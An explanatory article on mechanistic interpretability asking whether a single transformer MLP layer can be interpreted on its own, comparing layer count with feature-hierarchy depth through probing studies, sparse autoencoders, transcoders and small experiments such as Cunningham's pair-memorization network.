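# Feature hierarchy depth and layer count: when a single MLP layer can be interpreted on its own

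## What it means to interpret one MLP layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Almost all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks that each process the output of the block below. The number of blocks is the network's layer count. Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

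Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what the parts of a model compute. They often study one layer at a time, for example by trying to describe the function of the MLP in block 12. This approach assumes that the MLP has a function of its own.

### The block and the residual stream

At each token position a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream, which in a fairly small model may have 2,560 entries. Write h for this vector as it arrives at a block. The block computes

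h′ = h + attention(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(norm(h′))

where norm is a normalization step that rescales the vector to a standard size. (Attention also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) The plus signs matter most. Neither sublayer overwrites the stream; each computes a vector and adds it. After L blocks the stream therefore equals

h_L = h_0 + attention_1 + MLP_1 + attention_2 + MLP_2 + … + attention_L + MLP_L

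where h_0 is the embedding, a vector that the network stores for each token in its vocabulary. For a network of 32 blocks the sum has 65 terms. One last normalization and one matrix, the unembedding, turn the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this way of looking at the transformer, and much later work on the inside of language models starts from it.

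The final state of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from the sublayers, but those contributions depend on one another. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short undated note, explains that adding a vector v to the stream partway up changes the input to every later sublayer. The nonlinear function in the MLP, the normalization and attention to other positions then all alter what those sublayers add. If the terms were independent, the final state would shift only by v or some simple function of v. The note also points out that even a network with no residual stream can be written as a "sum" of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. The sum shows where the final vector came from, but not whether any single term means something.

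### Neurons, features and superposition

The MLP itself is a short formula:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned in training. The function σ acts on each entry separately. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; another, GELU, is a smoothed version of ReLU. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, adds a bias from b₁, and applies σ. The result is the neuron's activation, which is one entry of σ(W₁x + b₁). It scales a fixed output vector that goes back into the stream. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

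A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this name belongs to an athlete". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature's activation predict that the property is present and causally affect what the model does with it. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, so that the dot product of the direction with h measures how strongly the feature is on. The survey lists counterexamples, including features that occupy several dimensions, and treats this linear view as an approximation that holds in some settings.

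The standard way to look for a feature named in advance is to train a probe, a simple classifier (usually linear) that predicts the feature from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that any later layer uses it.

Linear probes also show why the nonlinear function σ matters. Suppose a layer only multiplied its input x by a matrix M, and a probe p read some property from the result. Since p·(Mx) = (Mᵀp)·x, the probe Mᵀp could read the same property directly from x. *Some additional SAE thoughts*, a blog post on sparse autoencoders, gives this argument and concludes that a network can make new information linearly available only through a nonlinear step. In a transformer, the MLPs are the obvious place for that step.

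Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. One can picture the first as pushing the number up and the second as pushing it down. If both are rare, they seldom occur together, and a ReLU can recover each almost perfectly, whereas the best linear readout recovers only half of the variance. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. But Shi and colleagues note that features with no overlap also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons.

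The evidence also relies on ablation and the logit lens. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average or with its value on another input, and measures how much the model's performance changes. A large change shows that something downstream depended on the component. A small change is harder to interpret because other components may supply the same information. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to get a provisional prediction without the remaining blocks. This prediction can be misleading because the architecture doesn't guarantee that a middle layer stores information in the format used at the last layer.

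### Three ways to read a single layer

People who interpret one MLP layer in isolation do one of three things, each of which relies on a different assumption about the layer.

Some researchers interpret an MLP layer one neuron at a time. They collect the passages on which a neuron is most active, describe what those passages have in common, and check which words the neuron's output vector makes more likely. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) attributes to earlier work the view that neurons detect text patterns and promote vocabulary items. This practice assumes that features line up with neurons. They might, because σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not. Polysemantic neurons are evidence against this assumption, and for some years they persuaded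 much of the field to study other units. The case for neurons has recently grown stronger. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned dictionaries meant to replace them, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. This result does not establish that those neurons sit in one layer.

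Others train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, on the layer's activations. The SAE is a small network that encodes an activation vector a as a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds a from z:

z = σ(W_in a + b_in),  â = W_out z + b_out

Training minimizes the squared error between a and â plus a penalty on the size of z, which keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_out is a candidate feature. Researchers may train an SAE on the neuron activations inside the MLP, on the MLP's output or on the residual stream. The choice matters for interpreting a single layer because the residual stream after block 12 contains the contributions of every block up to that point.

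An SAE does not need features to align with neurons, but it does assume that the layer's activations are a sparse sum of features and that these features are present in the layer in a form worth naming. *Some additional SAE thoughts* addresses a worry about the first assumption. In a layer of 100 neurons, a feature of length one that is spread evenly over all of them moves each neuron by only a tenth. GELU is nearly linear over so small a change, so the layer would pass the feature on without computing anything new from it. The post answers that the input has to grow by a factor of only √100 = 10, not 100, to restore the full nonlinearity, so spread-out features are workable as long as only a few are active at once. SAE dictionaries are also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained from another random starting point.

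An SAE describes the activations but not how the layer produced them. A transcoder addresses the computation. It has the same form, except that it takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = σ(W_in x + b_in),  MLP(x) ≈ W_out z + b_out

Each entry of z is now a small rule that adds a particular vector to the stream when the input contains a particular pattern. Interpreting the layer this way assumes that its whole mapping from input to output breaks up into a modest number of such rules, with few active at a time, and that each rule is a step that makes sense by itself. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", suggests that transcoders may differ less from plain neurons than they appear to.

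All three practices assume that a computation begins and ends within one layer. If five successive MLPs each contributed a fifth of the vector for "plays basketball", a transcoder could imitate one of them perfectly and still give a researcher rules for producing only a fifth of the vector. Reconstructing a layer well therefore does not show that the layer is a sensible unit to explain. Crosscoders, whose features span several layers, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features also help to predict the outputs of later MLPs, do not assume that a computation stays within one layer.

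### Layer count and hierarchy depth

Whether the assumption is safe depends on how layer count compares with hierarchy depth. Layer count is the number of blocks. Hierarchy depth is the length of the longest chain of features in which each must be computed from the ones before it by a nonlinear step. Each block contains one MLP, so a chain of ten MLP steps needs at least ten blocks, but a network can have any number of blocks beyond those its longest chain requires.

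Take the name "Michael Jordan", which a model might split into two tokens, and suppose that the network must retrieve the sport. (Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how a real language model does this for athletes.) Attention first copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", because an MLP acts on one position at a time. Then a single neuron can compute

this athlete = ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

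For Michael Jordan, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron is active. For Michael Smith or Keith Jordan the sum is 0, and for a name with neither token it is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron acts as an AND gate. In a later block, another neuron adds up the features of the basketball players that the model knows and writes "plays basketball" into the residual stream if the total exceeds a threshold. These are two successive nonlinear steps, so two MLPs in a 32-layer network could do all of it, and the other 30 could do other work or contribute to this computation.

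Suppose a single neuron had to recognize basketball players directly from the tokens. Its weighted sum would be a score for the first name plus a score for the surname. If that sum clears the threshold for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan, it must also clear it for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because those names use the same four scores. The neuron would then fire for a wrong name. The intermediate step of identifying the specific athlete avoids this error.

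Yet the same example shows that hierarchy depth is hard to define. A network with enough neurons could give every athlete a separate AND gate and let each gate write "plays basketball" straight into the stream. The chain would then have one step because the layer is wider, although the facts about basketball are the same. Even in the two-step chain, if no athlete's direction overlapped with another's, a weighted sum could already read off the sport, and by the argument about linear probes, the second step would compute nothing new. The threshold is needed only when the directions overlap, because it then suppresses the small false scores that other names produce. The number of steps therefore depends on whether "this athlete" counts as a feature and whether a cleaned-up copy of a feature counts as a new one. Barez and colleagues also stress that a network may use concepts for which people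 have no words, and a researcher who overlooks these will count too few steps.

Attention makes the steps harder to count. In the example it only moves a token, but it can also carry out steps itself. A small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs can continue a repeated sequence, predicting C after A B C A B. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed B last time. This takes two steps, and an analysis that looked only for MLP steps would find neither. For these reasons, nobody can read hierarchy depth directly off a trained network as they can its layer count, and the evidence about depth is mostly indirect.

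Whether a single MLP layer can be interpreted on its own depends on how the network builds features across its layers. If each layer computes new features from those produced by the layers below it, a researcher can describe an MLP by the features it adds. If the hierarchy of features is much shallower than the network, and several layers build the same feature together, an MLP from one of those layers may not make sense when studied alone.

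## The view that each layer adds a level of features

In the most familiar account of depth in neural networks, each layer adds one level of features. The first layer computes simple features of the input, the next combines them into slightly more complex ones, and so on up to the output. The number of layers would then roughly equal the depth of the feature hierarchy.

### Two results from 2020

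The clearest example comes from vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its early layers contain detectors for lines and short curves. Neurons in layer mixed3b respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Each neuron has positive weights from simpler curve detectors positioned along the curve and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. Neurons whose weights the team set by hand to match this description behaved much like the trained ones. Later neurons combine the curves into circles and spirals.

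The pattern continues in later layers. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways suppress each other, and then a later neuron responds to heads facing either direction. In a middle-to-late layer, a car neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

This is strong evidence for levels, because it comes from the weights that connect one feature to the next. But the design of InceptionV1 favours levels. Each neuron takes its input from the layer directly below, so information from layer 3 can reach layer 9 only through the layers between. In a transformer, block 20 can directly read what block 3 wrote to the residual stream. Even in InceptionV1, layers do not always correspond neatly to levels. After forming the car neuron, the network spreads the car feature in the next layer over several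 neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. Someone who studied only that layer would find traces of cars but not the computation that detects them.

The classic result for language models comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats each neuron's input weights, a row of W₁ in the MLP formula, as a key, and its output vector, the matching column of W₂, as the value stored under it. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, ten from each MLP of a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence openings that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

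The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responds to text that ends in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responds to passages about television shows that share no particular word. To check this, Geva and colleagues deleted the last word from the top examples of 1,600 neurons, which changed the activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

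These findings show only a coarse order, with two broad bands rather than sixteen levels. The experiment also did not test whether a topic neuron in layer 12 depends on anything that layer 11 computed. Some of the paper's other measurements fit a different account. For roughly a third of inputs, the top prediction read from the residual stream in the bottom few layers already matched the model's final answer. When an MLP changed the top prediction, the new one was rarely the MLP's own top prediction and usually a third word, a compromise between the stream's prediction and the MLP's.

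Later work has made the second result look less clear-cut. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) inspected the ten texts that most activated each of 50 random neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 neurons, and none for 35 of 50 SAE features. Only one person judged them, but the large gap from the 2020 result probably has more to do with the different standards of proof. Geva's students needed only three similar texts out of 25 to count a pattern, and they listed 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so many of those neurons may have been polysemantic.

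Ye and colleagues also ran an automated test, in which a language model describes a neuron or SAE feature and then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The neurons scored 0.71 and the SAE features 0.78. Neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68. Much of what makes a neuron easy to describe may therefore come from regularities in the text rather than from what the layer has learned to compute.

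### Probing two Llama models layer by layer

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) looked for the same order in two newer models, the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3b and the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct. Bogdan fed the models short texts and trained separate linear probes on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer.

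The tests ran from simple to complex. For single items, the texts had the form "An apple", and the probes predicted 20 properties, such as whether the object is edible, across 300 objects. For pairs, the probes predicted how likely an object is to appear in a scene, whether two things are related, or whether an animal would eat a food. In the food test, Bogdan trained the probes on herbivores and tested them on carnivores, or the reverse, so that they could not succeed by learning which foods go with the word "deer". For analogies, the probes had to tell "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from the same sentence with the last two words swapped. Each half of the swapped sentence still contains a related pair, so the error can be detected only by comparing the halves.

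In the small model, the accuracy of the probes peaked in the order that the view of successive levels predicts:

| What the probe reads | Layers where accuracy peaks (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Properties of one item | 2–7 |
| Relations between two items | 8–12 |
| Analogies between four items | 10–15 |

After each peak, accuracy declined as later layers represented other information. These results are good evidence for a hierarchy, because a model can hardly judge an analogy without representing the pairs, or the pairs without the items. They are weaker evidence that each layer is a level, because the three levels take up about fourteen layers and the layers for pairs and analogies overlap. Bogdan also tested grammar, which is usually said to come first. Probes for past, present and future tense did best in layers 3 to 5, but the difference between simple and perfect tenses became easier to read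 up to layer 14 and stayed that way. Bogdan judged the grammar results inconclusive.

Another experiment put about 100 words of fixed filler after the short text and probed the last word of the filler. The probes could still recover the content of the opening sentence, but they were now most accurate in much deeper layers. A deep layer may therefore hold a simple fact from earlier in the text, and its features need not be more abstract than those in a shallow layer.

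The 80-layer model did not follow this order. For pairs and for analogies, accuracy peaked in layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. If depth tracked abstraction, this pattern would mean that the model moved up the hierarchy, down, and up again. Bogdan suggests two speculative explanations. There may be two hierarchies, one for phrases and one for the wider text, or the model may return to its first local representations and revise them with information from the wider text. In roughly layers 40 to 70, the accuracy of probes on the attention outputs also zigzagged from one layer to the next, and the same layers tended to score high or low across different tests. This looks like a division of labour between neighbouring layers, which we would not expect if each layer simply added a level of features.

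Other evidence also suggests that features develop over broad regions of layers rather than one level per layer. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, 2026) finds that intrinsic dimension, a gauge of how complex a layer's features are, peaks in the middle layers. Cheng interprets the peak as a sign that models build their higher-order features there. Other researchers divide the network into four broad stages of inference.

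A probe's peak accuracy also does not identify the layer that computed a feature. If layers 8 to 12 each contributed part of a relation between two items, probe accuracy would rise over those five layers. The graph would look the same if one layer had computed the whole relation and the others had only made it easier to read.

### A transformer built from a grammar

Probing shows what trained models contain. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead proves, by construction, that a transformer could in principle work through a hierarchy one level at a time.

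They start from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, applied until only words remain. The grammar has depth d if every word lies exactly d replacements below the start symbol. A grammar that turns a sentence into clauses, clauses into phrases and phrases into words has depth 3. Its rules can't be recursive, so a clause can't contain another clause.

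Let S(p) be the set of words that may follow a sentence opening p. For any small number ε, Nandakumar and colleagues construct a transformer f that satisfies

Σ f(w | p) ≤ ε, summed over all words w not in S(p)

for every valid opening p. In words, the model gives almost no probability to an impossible next word. The construction uses d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 extra feed-forward layers, so its depth grows linearly with the depth of the grammar.

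The blocks work from the words upwards. Once the stream holds the symbols of level i, the attention heads in block i, one for each shape that a sentence's tree can take, bring together the symbols that belong to the same parent. The MLP then acts as a lookup table. If the symbols match the right-hand side of a rule, the MLP writes the parent symbol into a coordinate of the stream reserved for level i + 1. In the example, block 1 would find phrases and block 2 would find clauses. The residual connection keeps the lower levels available. After the blocks have parsed the opening, the extra feed-forward layers work down from the top of the tree to find which symbols, and finally which words, can come next.

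Each block's MLP has an exact meaning in this construction because it contains the rules of one level of the grammar. Depth is useful here because it lets the model work level by level. A machine that instead read the words in sequence and tracked every combination of unfinished symbols would need a number of states that grows exponentially with d.

The proof shows that this depth is enough, not that a network needs it. The grammars generate only finitely many sentences, so a network with exponentially many neurons could memorize them without separate levels. A trained network could also combine some levels and spread others over several layers. Even in the constructed network, most feed-forward layers do not match a level. For a grammar of depth 3, the network has 3 blocks that build up the parse and 22 extra layers that do not.

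The construction also doesn't show what training produces. Nandakumar and colleagues chose the weights themselves, made attention depend only on word positions, and gave the symbols separate coordinates with no superposition. They leave open how training would lead to a compressed version. They point to experiments in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained 12-layer transformers on artificial grammars with sentences of up to 729 tokens. Those models generated nearly perfect sentences, and linear probes could recover the grammar's symbols from the final layer. These results are evidence that trained transformers represent the levels of a grammar, but they don't show that each block computes one level.

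### What success with one layer shows

If each layer adds a level of features, interpreting a single MLP on its own should work, and sometimes it does. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of the MLP in a small transformer. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096 candidate features. One of the team scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The scorer judged how clear each explanation was and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effect on the output, and a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not even guess what the neuron represented.

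One feature responds to Arabic script. Tokens in that script are 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron matches the feature, and 27 neurons have substantial weights in its direction. Raising the feature makes Arabic characters more likely in the output, and setting it to zero hurts the model's predictions on Arabic text. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the MLP's activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP provides. With an SAE of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

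This is a strong case that features can be meaningful where neurons are not, but it offers little evidence about layers. The transformer had only one block, with a single MLP, so the experiment could not have found a feature that several layers build together. Bricken and colleagues also warned that their results might carry over less well to deeper models, because features in a one-layer network affect the output almost linearly, which makes the features themselves more likely to be linear.

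Arora and colleagues worked with a model of realistic depth, Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences per template to select neurons and 40 to test them. A circuit is the selected set of neurons. To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit C accounts for, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and computed

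faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with everything fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest alone, in which case a result near 0 means that the circuit left nothing important out.

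About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, matching SAE features at the same circuit size. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse for two reasons. First, they used the entries of the MLP's output vector as units, and circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those entries. Second, they estimated each unit's importance with integrated gradients, a noisier method that averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces the nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs one backward pass through the network.

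The team's second experiment shows how widely the neurons of a circuit can scatter across layers. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The team picked out 23 neurons with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Layers in which its neurons sit |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
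| Texas | 6, 21 |
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 30, 31 |

The order from top to bottom partly supports the view that each layer adds a level, since the Dallas neurons come first and the neurons that promote the word "Austin" come last. The team also changed the activations of each group, with the expected effect for five of the six. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

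But the groups for "state" and "capital" each span more than fifteen layers, and the Texas group has one neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 21. A researcher who studied only the MLP in layer 21 would find neurons for "state", "Texas" and "say a capital". Each neuron has a readable role, but the layer as a whole doesn't correspond to a step in the reasoning. Similarly, Google DeepMind researchers studying athletes found a neuron for baseball players among MLPs that they struggled to explain individually.

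### What the view predicts

A researcher can test whether layers form successive levels without first deciding which features count as separate steps. If each layer builds on the features below it, later layers must depend on earlier ones. The researcher can remove what block 10 added to the stream and measure how much the outputs of blocks 11 onwards change. The outputs should change a lot if the blocks are levels, because the later blocks lose inputs they need, and only a little if the blocks mostly make parallel contributions to the same sum. Some change is certain either way, because each block reads the whole stream.

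Harder inputs should also use more layers. A four-step reasoning question needs a longer chain of features than a one-step question, so the model should still be computing new features in layers that add little on the easier question. Researchers can test this by estimating how many layers a model needs per reasoning step, or by comparing how many layers it uses on easy and hard problems. If a model used all its layers in the same way for both, that would be evidence against the view.

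Finally, each feature should first appear in one identifiable layer. A probe should fail to find the feature before that layer and succeed after it. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained linear probes for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, at every layer of ten models. The models shared a rough order, with word frequency easiest to read in early layers and emotional and sensory properties later. But when the words appeared in real sentences, the probes kept 80 to 90% of their best performance over large parts of the network. When the model received each word alone, the peaks were sharper and came later.

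The layer at which a feature seems to appear therefore depends partly on how the researcher collects the activations. Linear probes can also miss a feature that the model stores nonlinearly, and several layers of steady improvement can look like one broad plateau. A fair test of this prediction has to include ablation, to check whether removing a particular MLP prevents the feature from forming.

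## The view that the feature hierarchy is shallower than the network

In January 2024 Hoagy Cunningham, who had worked on an early paper about sparse autoencoders, wrote in the LessWrong post *Some additional SAE thoughts* that if the hierarchy of features is much shallower than the network, nobody should expect to be able to interpret the network's MLP layers in isolation. Cunningham accepted that features form hierarchies but doubted that the hierarchies need to be deep enough to fill all the layers.

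Training adjusts the weights of every layer, including the extra layers that the longest chain of features does not need. These extra layers can lower the loss by helping to compute features that other layers also help compute. Each MLP might then compute a small part of many features and complete few of them.

### Finished and half-built features

Suppose that layer 20 reads a feature, and that everything needed to compute it is in the residual stream after layer 10. Any one of the nine layers in between could do the whole computation. Several of them could also each add part of the feature's vector, in which case the activations used to train an SAE on layer 15 would contain only a partial feature. SAE training doesn't distinguish partial features from finished ones, so part of the dictionary would represent partial features.

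Cunningham gave two tentative reasons why training might spread a feature across layers. Sharing the work might let the network build more features at the same time. Or sharing might have no disadvantage, in which case it would be common because there are so many ways to do it. With nine available layers, there are 9 ways to choose a single layer and 502 ways to choose two or more, before counting the different ways to divide the work among them.

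Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, worked out a more formal counting argument of this kind. They consider an MLP network of width W and depth L whose task breaks up into P basic parts, combined two at a time. The shallowest network that can do this has L* = ⌈log₂(P + 1)⌉ layers. Let ρ be the fraction of all successful weight settings, by volume, that respect this division into parts, in the sense that each neuron depends on only a few others. For networks deeper than L*, they derive

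ρ(W, L) ≤ ρ(W, L*) · W^(−P(L − L*))

With three parts, L* is 2, and in a network ten neurons wide each extra layer lowers this bound by a factor of 1,000. The team also trained small networks that each draw one picture. They varied the depth by up to three layers either way and measured how many weights they could change slightly without spoiling the picture's subject. This measure peaked at a particular depth for each picture and was lower in shallower and deeper networks.

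The count treats all successful weight settings as equally likely, but training reaches some more often than others. Do and colleagues themselves argue that training tends to find orderly solutions because they lie in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights do little harm. They ran no experiments on transformers. A disorderly solution in their sense may also tangle features within one layer rather than across several, so their result only loosely supports Cunningham's second reason.

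The post's main example of a feature that forms over several layers is geographic location. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and Pythia models. At every layer they trained a linear probe to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the residual stream. The probes improved smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In the largest Llama-2 model, the probe 60% of the way through explained 91% of the variance for places outside its training set. An SAE trained at that depth might find a latitude direction, but it is unclear what one would find in the layers where the probes are still improving.

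The smooth curve doesn't prove that latitude is ever half-built. It is an average over thousands of places, and the model may finish locating Paris in layer 6 and Osaka in layer 14. The probe may also assemble latitude from simpler features. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if the model had a yes-or-no feature in_c for each country c, a probe could compute

latitude ≈ Σ (latitude of c) × in_c, summed over all countries

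and put every place at the centre of its country. If each country feature appeared complete in one layer, and different countries appeared in different layers, the probe would improve smoothly without any half-built features. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. In the largest model, the error for places in the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes placed the missing countries correctly relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, and they could not rule out a set of regional features that cross borders.

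The number of layers a model uses to compute location also varies. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models tuned to work out locations from descriptions. In most settings, the probes' error kept falling until close to the final layer. The comparison is rough because these probes were small MLPs and the inputs were descriptions, but models do not seem to finish computing location at any fixed depth.

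### A network that memorizes pairs

Cunningham trained a small model to see whether a network finishes processing an example in one layer. The model has no attention, only a stack of MLPs with residual connections. Each input selects one item from each of two lists. With 500 items per list, the input is a vector of 1,000 numbers, with a single 1 in each half and zeros elsewhere. A learned projection maps this to a hidden vector as wide as the output, and each MLP adds to that vector. The network had to learn which output belongs to each pair in its dataset.

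Given enough neurons, a single MLP could solve this task with one AND gate per pair, like the neuron for Michael Jordan in the first section, so the task doesn't need the other layers.

Cunningham read a provisional answer from the hidden vector after each layer, as the logit lens does, and computed its loss. For all three dataset sizes, the loss fell almost in a straight line, at least in the later layers, and somewhat faster towards the end. The average loss could fall this way if each layer completely solved its own subset of pairs, or if every layer improved the answer for every pair. In the first case, the loss on any one pair would drop suddenly at a single layer. Cunningham plotted five randomly chosen pairs, and the loss on each fell more or less continuously.

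To check that these five were typical, Cunningham counted a pair as learned once its loss was below 0.1 and plotted the fraction learned after each layer. Most pairs passed the threshold only near the end, with some variation. The fraction was higher for larger datasets, which Cunningham took as evidence that spreading the work over layers is more efficient than dividing the pairs among them. That inference is weak because the experiment had no comparison network that had to finish each pair in one layer.

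In the last test, Cunningham looked for a decisive layer by computing, for single pairs, the gradient norm of the correct output's score with respect to each layer's weights. This norm measures how strongly the score responds to small changes in those weights. If one layer determined the answer, its norm should stand out, but none did. However, a layer may contribute a lot to an answer that is not very sensitive to its weights, so ablating the layers one by one would have been a more direct test.

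The threshold makes the answers look later than they are. Suppose that there are 500 possible outputs, that the loss is the usual cross-entropy, and that the correct output's score exceeds all the others by m. Then

loss = ln(1 + 499e^(−m))

If each of ten layers adds 1 to m, the loss starts at 6.2 and falls by about 1 per layer at first. The correct output has the highest score from the first layer on, but the loss drops below 0.1 only after the ninth, when the model gives that output a probability of more than 90%. Equal contributions from every layer would therefore produce both the nearly straight line and a loss that gets close to zero only in the last layers. However, the loss would also fall more slowly at the end, whereas in Cunningham's networks it fell faster, so the later layers probably contributed more.

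Cunningham did not consider the experiment decisive, but it made it seem more likely that real models refine many of their features layer by layer. Cunningham was more speculative in suggesting that the intermediate parts have no particularly natural representation. The claim about interpreting single MLPs depends on this idea, because if layer 5 added "in Europe" to the stream and layer 8 added "in Scandinavia", a researcher could say what each layer did even though neither had finished computing latitude. Cunningham proposed training SAEs on every layer of the Llama models that Gurnee and Tegmark had studied, to see whether earlier layers contain a direction similar to latitude.

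### A task of known depth

The pairs task has no hierarchy, so it cannot show how a network spreads out features that depend on one another. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied transformers on a hierarchical task whose optimal solution they could write down step by step. They wanted to explain why multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation similarly, but their setup also shows what a transformer does with more layers than it needs.

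They generated artificial sentences from a tree with four levels. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these into two more, and so on until there are 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand in four ways. Two artificial languages share the rules at the upper levels but have their own at the lower ones.

The best possible prediction of the next token comes from belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities along the branches of a tree. It first works upwards from the tokens seen so far. For a symbol b with two children, the belief in b is

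u(b) = Σ u_left(a₁) × u_right(a₂), summed over all pairs (a₁, a₂) that b can expand into

After working out beliefs for three levels in this way, the algorithm takes four more steps down the branch that leads to the next token. A tree with L levels takes (L − 1) + L = 2L − 1 steps, or seven here. Each step is nonlinear because it multiplies beliefs together, and it needs the results of the previous step.

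Doshi and colleagues designed a theoretical network with one layer for each step and compared it with trained eight-layer transformers. In both, a sentence and its translation had similar representations in the middle layers, where the shared upper levels of the tree are active, and less similar representations near the input and output. A linear map from the transformer's layers could recover the beliefs that the theory assigns to each depth. Transformers with other numbers of layers showed the same rise and fall in similarity, stretched over their whole depth, as long as they had enough layers for the computation.

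This supports the first half of Cunningham's argument, since a transformer with spare layers spreads its computation across them instead of finishing in seven and leaving the rest idle. The support for the second half is weaker because the stretched pattern comes from the whole residual stream, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. The pattern might look the same if each step took place in a single layer, but in a different layer for different sentences. Nobody in this study tried to interpret an individual MLP. Even if several layers build a belief together, it may be readable at every stage, for example if it begins as a vague guess about a symbol and becomes more certain.

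Even in this task, which the researchers designed themselves, the depth has no single value. When every tree has the same shape, a transformer can replace the four downward steps with one larger step, because each downward result depends only on the upward beliefs and the previous downward result. This shortcut takes L + 1 = 5 steps instead of seven. Trained transformers came close to one method or the other, depending on the amount of training data and how often sentences mixed the two languages. They resembled the five-step method with no mixing and the seven-step method with a mixing rate of 10%. An eight-layer network may therefore have either one or three spare layers for the same four-level grammar.

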